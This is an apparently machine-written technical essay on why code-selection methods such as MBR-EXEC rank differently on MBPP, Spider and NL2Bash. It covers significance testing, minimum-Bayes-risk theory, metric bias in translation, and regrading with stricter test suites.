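In the copied rows, MBR-EXEC leads Coder-Reviewer by 0.7 points on Spider and trails the Reviewer by 3.9 points on MBPP. Both benchmarks are graded by running programs, so the type of metric can't explain why the order changes. Another explanation is needed only if the gaps are real, which should be checked first.

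Two sources of chance affect these scores. One is the draw of candidates. The ±0.3 that Shi and colleagues give for MBR-EXEC on MBPP shows how much the score varied when they repeated the selection with new candidates for the same 500 problems. The other is the choice of problems. MBPP's authors could have collected a different 500 problems of the same kind, and the score would then have been somewhat different. If a method solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error from this source is

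$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 63% on MBPP's 500 problems has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, about seven times the reported ±0.3. On Spider's 1,034 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points at a score of 64% and 1.3 at 75%. The true score for problems of this kind usually lies within two standard errors of the measured score, a range of more than eight points on MBPP.

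MBR-EXEC's 12.8-point lead over greedy decoding on Spider easily passes this check. Even if the two scores came from unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, so the lead is nearly six times as large. The evidence for the 3.9-point gap on MBPP is weaker. The same calculation gives a standard error of 3.0 points, and a gap of 3.9 points or more would arise by chance about one time in five.

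That calculation is too pessimistic, however, because both methods were tested on the same problems. Problems that both methods solve, or that both fail, don't show which method is better. A paired test called McNemar's test therefore uses only the problems that one method solves and the other fails. It assumes the methods are equally good, so that each of these problems is equally likely to favor either one, and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

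The 3.9-point gap on MBPP means that the Reviewer solved about 20 more problems than MBR-EXEC. Whether that is convincing depends on how often the two methods disagreed:

| Problems on which only one method succeeded | Reviewer right | MBR-EXEC right | Chance of so uneven a split if the methods were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 3% |
| 120 | 70 | 50 | 8% |
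| 160 | 90 | 70 | 13% |

The gap is significant at the usual 5% level if the methods' results differed on fewer than about 95 of the 500 problems. A difference that small is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the published averages.

On Spider, the 0.7-point gap is about seven of the 1,034 questions. It would be statistically significant only if there were nine or fewer questions that one method got right and the other got wrong, such as eight in favor of MBR-EXEC and one in favor of Coder-Reviewer. The methods' rules are so different that there were almost certainly more such questions, so the gap is no evidence that MBR-EXEC is better.

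The other models' results support the same conclusion. On Spider, Coder-Reviewer beat MBR-EXEC with six of the eight models, and on MBPP, MBR-EXEC beat the Reviewer alone with seven of the eight. The order in the LEVER paper's tables is therefore a peculiarity of Codex002. Results from eight models are better evidence than a single pair of scores, although they aren't eight independent experiments, because the models were tested on the same problems.

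If two methods disagree on a share $d$ of a benchmark's $n$ problems, the standard error of the gap between their scores is at most $\sqrt{d/n}$. If they disagree on 10% of the problems, this limit is 1.4 points on MBPP and 1.0 on Spider, so a convincing gap would need to be nearly three points on MBPP or two on Spider. A study that compares seven methods and highlights the winner needs an even larger gap, because the best of seven scores is probably partly due to luck.

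Researchers could run paired tests on some of these methods without drawing new samples, because Shi and colleagues released their Codex programs for all three benchmarks and the results of running them. This data is enough to count the problems on which MBR-EXEC and another method disagree.

### Why the three scores can't be averaged

A method's average score across MBPP, Spider and NL2Bash has no clear meaning, because the scores are in different units. One more point on MBPP means that the method solved five more of the 500 problems, but a method can gain a BLEU point on NL2Bash without producing any more working commands.

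Averaging can also change the order of the methods. The following table uses the Codex002 scores from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Average of MBPP and Spider | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 67.2 | 65.9 |
| MBR-EXEC | 69.1 | 65.2 |

MBR-EXEC is ahead by almost two points on MBPP and Spider, which are graded by running the code. Including NL2Bash, which is graded by BLEU score, puts the Reviewer ahead, partly because of MBR-EXEC's doubtful result there.

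The size of a BLEU point also depends on the version of the metric. *Generating Data for Symbolic Language with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same three benchmarks but scores NL2Bash by token-level BLEU-4 and Spider by exact set match and test-suite accuracy, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of the two selection studies.

A summary across all three benchmarks could instead report each score separately and count wins, as in the table for the eight models. Counting wins avoids mixing units, but it treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 10 points.

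### Do newer models gain less from selection?

Research on newer models has mostly used other benchmarks, so the evidence about whether selection still helps is indirect. It suggests that selection now adds fewer percentage points for strong models, mainly because they make fewer mistakes.

The Spider results from 2022 show the start of this trend. For each model, the table compares picking a random, unfiltered query with using the best selection method, so the difference includes the benefit of the filter.

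| Model | Random pick (%) | Best method (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-6B | 19.0 | 41.5 | 22.5 |
| Codex-Cushman | 40.2 | 60.4 | 20.2 |
| Codex001 | 46.0 | 65.3 | 19.3 |
| Codex002 | 62.8 | 75.2 | 12.4 |

The strongest model gained the least from selection, but weaker models did not always gain more. Some models weaker than InCoder-6B also gained less than it did. Selection needs at least one correct candidate to choose from, so it helps most when a model is right some of the time. Gains did not decline in this way on MBPP, where every model in the study solved less than 54% of the problems with a random pick. The three Codex models all gained between 12 and 14 points there.

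HumanEval allows a rough comparison over time. In 2022, choosing randomly among Codex002's programs solved 44.0% of the problems, and the best selection method in the study by Zhang and colleagues solved 62.5%, a gain of 18.5 points. For the newer models that Cho and colleagues tested in 2026, the average gain was only 7.2 points, from a baseline of 75.4%. Selection eliminated a similar share of the failures, 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2026. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the newer experiments used stricter tests and ten candidates instead of 25. Still, the smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that selection methods have become less effective.

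Weak models still have a lot to gain from better selection. In 2025 experiments by Cao and colleagues, for example, CodeRSA beat a random pick by about 15 points with Llama-3-8B on HumanEval+. A small model that runs on a laptop is therefore a better test of selection methods than the best commercial models.

MBPP leaves almost no room for selection to improve the strongest models' scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 96.8%, so perfect selection could add at most 3.2 points, or 16 of the 500 problems. If two selection methods disagreed on ten of those problems, one would have to be right on at least nine for the difference to be statistically significant.

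## Why does the metric change which selection method looks best?

A selection method has an advantage when it compares candidates with one another the same way the benchmark compares a submission with the reference program. Voting by output suits execution grading, and voting by text suits BLEU. The two methods can pick different programs from the same batch, and each pick can score higher than the other under the metric that matches its method.

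### The best choice depends on the loss

Suppose a benchmark scores a submission $p$ by its loss $L(p, r)$, where $r$ is the reference program. Nobody choosing a submission knows $r$, but some programs are more likely to be the reference than others. If $P(r)$ is that probability, the expected loss of submitting $p$ is

$$\sum_{r} P(r)\, L(p, r)$$

and the best submission is the program with the lowest expected loss. If the $N$ candidates in $\mathcal P$ are random draws from the same distribution, an average over them estimates this sum:

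$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{q \in \mathcal P} L(p, q)$$

Minimizing this average is MBR decoding with the benchmark's own loss. With enough candidates, no other choice of loss does better on average. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) describes MBR decoding as choosing the output with the lowest expected error instead of the one with the highest probability. *Query and Conquer* (2025) uses the same framework to justify voting on the results of SQL queries.

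Each of three simple metrics makes a different method the best one:

| What the benchmark rewards | Expected loss of a candidate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| The reference's exact text | 1 minus the probability of that text | The single most probable program, as in selection by total likelihood |
| The reference's outputs | 1 minus the combined probability of all programs with the same outputs | A program from the largest group, as in MBR-EXEC |
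| Text similar to the reference | Minus the average similarity to the possible references | The most typical text, as in MBR-BLEU |

The argument assumes that the candidates are calibrated, meaning that if 60% of them behave a certain way, that behavior is right about 60% of the time. Real models don't fully meet this condition. Menet and colleagues show that if a model's programs and tests were both perfectly calibrated, MBR-EXEC and choosing by generated tests would give the same result in expectation.

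A low sampling temperature also distorts the vote. Suppose one token determines which of four programs a model writes. Three are correct but written differently, and each has a probability of 0.2. The fourth is wrong and has a probability of 0.4. At temperature 1, 60% of the samples are correct. At 0.3, the setting Shi and colleagues mostly used, only 23% are correct, so a vote by output would probably pick the wrong program.

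Text metrics also require assuming that the candidates reflect the style of the benchmark's authors, as well as what a correct program does. Solved examples in the prompt help because they show the model that style.

### Five candidates and two winners

Suppose someone asks for the latest date in a table, and a model writes five SQL queries. Candidates A, B and C are correct, but one uses `MAX`, one uses a nested query and one ranks the rows. D and E are nearly identical, and both are wrong because they sort the dates in ascending order and return the earliest. The reference query sorts in descending order, so it differs from D and E by little more than the word `DESC`.

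Suppose the text similarity is 0.2 between any two correct candidates, 0.9 between the two wrong ones, and 0.3 between a correct candidate and a wrong one. The reference has a similarity of 0.9 to D and E and 0.3 to the others.

| Candidates | Output vote: total loss | Text vote: total similarity | Grade by execution | Grade by similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (correct) | **2** | 1.0 | Pass | 0.3 |
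| D and E (wrong) | 3 | **1.8** | Fail | **0.9** |

Candidate A disagrees with D and E, so its loss is 2. Candidate D disagrees with A, B and C, so its loss is 3. The output vote therefore picks a correct query. A's text similarities to the other four candidates add up to 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0, and D's add up to 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.8, so the text vote picks D or E. Execution grading makes the output vote look better and text grading makes the text vote look better, even though the candidates and each method's choice are the same under both metrics.

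The second result depends on the reference. If the reference were identical to A, text grading would give A 1.0 and D only 0.3. The text vote has the advantage on average, but not on every request. If each of the five candidates is equally likely to be the reference text, D has an expected similarity of (1 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3)/5, or 0.56, compared with 0.40 for A. Under the same assumption, however, A has a 60% chance of giving the same output as the reference, compared with 40% for D.

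Voting by text often works under execution grading too. Jain and colleagues picked the candidate that shared the largest number of distinct tokens with the others. This beat a random pick in 13 of 15 combinations of model and Python benchmark, and it raised Codex002's MBPP score from 53.6% to 58.0%. Programs that share most of their tokens evidently tend to behave alike.

The same method gained less on tasks with text metrics. With Codex002, it added 1.5 BLEU points on French-to-English translation and lost 0.2 on translating mathematical statements into a formal language. BLEU points can't be compared with percentages of solved problems, but there is no sign in these results that text voting works only when the grader also compares text. Jain and colleagues suggest that a missing word is stronger evidence of a different meaning in code than in prose.

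### How closely MBR-EXEC matches each grader

The original version of MBR-EXEC compares candidates differently on each of the three benchmarks.

| | Comparison between candidates | Comparison with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | Results on the question's database | Results on the same database |
| MBPP | Outputs on the first test input | Outputs on all three test inputs |
| NL2Bash | Token-level BLEU, after a parser check | Character-level BLEU |

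MBR-EXEC's selection criterion matches the grading most closely on Spider. Two candidate queries that return the same result either both pass or both fail, provided that MBR-EXEC and the grader treat details such as row order alike. MBR-EXEC therefore succeeds whenever the reference's result is the most common one among the candidates, and it can submit any query that returns that result.

When selection and grading use the same database, they also miss the same mistakes. Suppose the question about cars with more than 4 cylinders is run on a database whose cars have 8, 6, 6 and 3. Two candidates correctly use `> 4`, two use `>= 4`, and three omit the condition. The first four return 3 and outvote the three that return 4. Any of the four would pass, including the two wrong ones. If one of the 6-cylinder cars had 4 cylinders instead, the `> 4` queries would return 2, the `>= 4` queries 3, and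 the three without a condition 4, so the vote would pick a query with no condition.

The 2022 studies didn't regrade their chosen queries on additional databases, so it isn't clear how much of MBR-EXEC's gain on Spider comes from such coincidences. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) uses a design that could separate that part of the gain from the rest. Its system takes fifty candidate queries per question, groups them by their results, and answers only if the largest group is big enough. The paper treats the check that forms the groups and the check that labels an answer correct as separate choices, and concludes that the labels determine how risky the system appears.

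Recent work still votes using the same database that will later supply the answer. *ReToolSQL* (2026) samples 16 queries, runs them on the target database and submits one from the largest group with matching results, on the grounds that correct queries are more likely to agree than wrong ones. Before voting, it discards queries that return nothing. This removes a common source of accidental agreement, but also removes correct queries when the right answer is an empty table.

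On MBPP, MBR-EXEC runs candidates on one of the three inputs that the grader uses. Candidates that produce the same output on that input can still get different grades. If the largest group with matching outputs has ten programs and eight pass all three assertions, the outcome depends on which one the likelihood tie-break selects. Using one of the grader's inputs still helps, because a program that is wrong on that input is certain to fail.

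Shi and colleagues put the first assertion in the prompt, which gave the model the required output for the input used in the vote. This probably made candidates more likely to agree on the right output for that input than for a new one. MBR-EXEC doesn't use the required output to choose between candidates, but someone using the method in practice could discard every candidate that gets it wrong.

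On NL2Bash, the vote uses token-level BLEU and the grader uses character-level BLEU. In the earlier example of deleting old log files, reordering the conditions gives a token-level score of 0 and a character-level score of 0.98, so the two versions would count as unrelated in the vote but almost identical in grading.

By the expected-loss argument, character-level MBR-BLEU should do best on NL2Bash, because its loss is exactly the benchmark's metric. But Shi and colleagues found that their version of MBR-EXEC did better than every other method they tried, including MBR-BLEU. The parser check may have helped, since they found that it made token-level voting more consistent. A batch of 25 commands may also be too small a sample of how people write Bash for using the benchmark's own metric to matter.

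Zhang and colleagues later reported low NL2Bash scores for MBR-EXEC, but these probably come from ties in the vote rather than from BLEU, so they aren't good evidence of the metric's influence.

### Evidence from machine translation

Translation researchers can test the effect of the metric more directly, because they can score the same translations with many metrics. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, 2024) generated 128 translations of each text with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used MBR decoding with a range of metrics to choose among them. Every metric that uses a reference translation gave its highest score to the translations chosen with that same metric.

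The table shows two of these metrics, averaged over all the language pairs. MetricX is a neural network that estimates how bad a translation's errors are, so lower scores are better.

| How the translation was chosen | BLEU (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 26.4 | 1.58 |
| MBR decoding with BLEU | **27.1** | 1.61 |
| MBR decoding with MetricX | 18.1 | **0.66** |

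The two MBR methods chose from the same candidates, and which one looks better depends on the metric. The MetricX choices score nine points lower than the BLEU choices on BLEU, but their MetricX error score is less than half as high.

Human raters then marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing with a single neural metric didn't generally improve on greedy decoding and was sometimes significantly worse, even though other neural metrics had scored those translations as better. In one example, a Chinese seller says an item hasn't shipped yet. Two neural metrics gave a higher score to a fluent translation saying the item was out of stock. Choosing by the average rank across several metrics did beat greedy decoding, presumably because the metrics don't all make the same mistakes.

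Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, using another translation model and 20 candidates. On English-to-Chinese translation, choosing candidates with the neural metric COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. Part of the improvement carried over to related metrics, so evaluating with a closely related metric is not an independent test. By the same reasoning, grading NL2Bash with character-level BLEU is a weak check on a method that chooses by token-level BLEU.

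Selecting outputs with a metric doesn't always beat greedy decoding on that metric. In the same English-to-Chinese experiment, MBR decoding with BLEU scored 44.3 on BLEU, slightly below greedy decoding's 44.5 but above MBR decoding with any of the other three metrics. The main risk of grading with BLEU is therefore that it makes other selection methods look worse, rather than that it makes text voting look extremely good.

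A translation metric is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, whereas passing good tests is close to what a programmer wants. A selection method that scores higher because it resembles good tests has therefore found better programs. The resemblance becomes a problem when selection and grading share the same errors, such as the coincidental matches on Spider.

### Regrading the same programs with stricter tests

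Experiments on Python can change the metric while keeping the language, problems and candidates fixed. In *DOCE*, Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) drew 50 candidates per problem from several code models and scored the chosen programs on both the original MBPP tests and the much stricter MBPP+ tests.

Two of the methods use tests differently. The sample-test filter discards candidates that fail the example tests supplied with the problem, and submits the first of the rest. It uses expected outputs only for those few examples. MBR-EXEC runs the candidates on the grading tests' inputs and selects one by a vote based on their outputs, without seeing the expected outputs. All scores are percentages of problems solved.

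| Model | Original tests: sample-test filter | Original tests: MBR-EXEC | MBPP+: sample-test filter | MBPP+: MBR-EXEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | **77.4** | 64.0 | **60.8** | 57.8 |
| CodeLlama-13B | **81.9** | 73.9 | 64.7 | **67.2** |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | **87.4** | 84.0 | 72.6 | **78.6** |

The filter beats MBR-EXEC with all three models on the original tests, but with only one on the stricter tests of MBPP+. For each model, the stricter tests shift the comparison by 9 to 11 points in favor of MBR-EXEC. The size of this shift is more convincing than the reversals, because the 2.5-point gap for CodeLlama-13B could be chance. On HumanEval, the shift is 8 to 10 points in the same direction.

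The filter probably has an advantage on the original tests because its example tests come from the same small set as the grader's. Many programs that pass the examples fail on the additional inputs in MBPP+. The filter's scores drop by 15 to 17 points there, while MBR-EXEC's drop by 5 to 7.

MBR-EXEC also had an advantage because it voted on the grading inputs. When it votes on all of them, MBPP candidates that agree always get the same grade, as on Spider. But the vote may not need that much overlap with the grading inputs. When Li and colleagues applied the filter and then MBR-EXEC, five inputs per problem were enough to reach the best MBPP+ score, although the grader used far more.

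The two methods combined also beat either one alone under both sets of tests, scoring 89.1% and 82.1% with DeepSeek-Coder. This makes the combination a safer choice than a method that leads under only one metric.

The consequences are more serious when a method can keep sampling until a program passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the original MBPP and HumanEval tests to accept programs and the stricter tests to check them. Weaker models produced a higher share of programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones.

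Suppose a weak model's programs are correct 30% of the time, wrong but able to pass the original tests 10% of the time, and rejected the rest of the time. If a user keeps sampling until a program passes, it will be correct with probability

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.1} = 0.75$$

More attempts can't raise this figure. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will always do better. But if the original tests are also used for grading, the weak model appears to be right 100% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues found real cases in which even unlimited sampling would not let a weaker model match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

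In one calculation that penalized submitting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even when extra samples were free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. Counting these wrong programs as correct makes large batches of samples look more useful than they are.

### Other reasons the ranking changes

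The metric can change how selection methods rank, but it doesn't necessarily explain every difference in results among MBPP, Spider and NL2Bash. The benchmarks also differ in programming language, in the kinds of mistakes models make, and in the information available to the selection methods.

The programming language also affects how well a selection method works. MBPP and Spider are both graded by running the code, but choosing a program by comparing candidates' outputs helps more on MBPP, perhaps because unrelated wrong SQL queries often return the same simple result.

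The quality of the test inputs can affect how well a selection method scores, even within a single language. With Codex002, Zhang and colleagues found that MBR-EXEC scored 63.9% on the hand-checked MBPP problems, compared with 58.8% for a random pick, but 50.5% compared with 49.2% on HumanEval. Both benchmarks use Python, the same prompt format and execution grading. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor HumanEval result to weaker inputs, which they took from the examples in the problem descriptions.

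Voting also needs variety among the candidates. When Li and colleagues raised CodeLlama-13B's sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.6, the average candidate's score on the original MBPP tests fell from 60.7% to 52.5%, but MBR-EXEC's score rose from 67.5% to 73.9%. Its gain over a random pick therefore grew from 6.8 to 21.4 points with the same model and metric. A comparison of selection methods at one temperature may not hold at another, such as the temperatures below 0.5 that Shi and colleagues had recommended for Codex.

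The ranking of methods can also reverse depending on the model's strength. On MBPP+, the sample-test filter beats MBR-EXEC by 3.0 points with CodeLlama-7B but loses by 6.0 with DeepSeek-Coder. A vote like MBR-EXEC's works best when correct programs are common enough to form the largest group. On average, 42% of CodeLlama-7B's candidates were correct, compared with 59% of DeepSeek-Coder's, so an example with a known answer helped the weaker model more.

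Another possible cause is the share of programs that crash. Any method that avoids crashes gains under execution grading, however it chooses among the remaining programs, and on Spider much of the benefit of selection comes from this alone. Text grading hardly rewards it. For example, leaving out the closing quotation mark in the log-deletion command makes it impossible to run:

```bash
find . -type f -name "*.log -mtime +7 -delete
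```

The broken command has a character-level BLEU score of 0.94 against the reference. Replacing it with a working command could therefore raise an execution score from 0 to 1, but a BLEU score by at most 0.06. This may be one reason the parser check made so little difference on NL2Bash. The share of crashes also affects the results, but the size of its effect depends on the metric.

Weak tests give the same credit to correct and nearly correct programs, so they can also make good and bad selection methods look alike. The regrading experiment with MBPP+ shows how large this effect can be, but it compares two versions of execution grading, so it doesn't show what would happen if a benchmark switched from text-based to execution grading.

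### The missing experiment on NL2Bash

A direct test would apply several selection methods to the same set of candidate commands and grade each choice by both BLEU and execution. No published study appears to have done this for NL2Bash. In the closest work, Westenfelder and colleagues tested ways of grading pairs of commands but didn't compare selection methods.

The 300 corrected tasks would be a good starting point, since each has a working environment and two correct commands. A researcher could sample 25 commands per task and choose one by likelihood, one by text similarity and one by output. If the expected-loss argument explains the difference between the benchmarks, choosing by text similarity should do relatively better under BLEU, and choosing by output should do relatively better under execution. Using the second correct command as the reference would show how much the BLEU ranking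 depends on one author's style.

A study with 300 tasks could detect only fairly large differences between methods. If two methods disagreed on 20% of the tasks, the standard error of the gap between their execution scores would be up to 2.6 percentage points, so a convincing lead would have to be about five points.

Output voting could also do worse in Bash than in Python or SQL. Agarwal and colleagues give three ways to list all the files under a folder: `tree`, `ls -R` and `find` with `-print`. Each formats the list differently. A vote that requires identical output would put each command in its own group, so two copies of the same wrong command could win. The study would need a more flexible way to compare outputs, and if it used the same comparison for selection and grading, output voting would again have an advantage.
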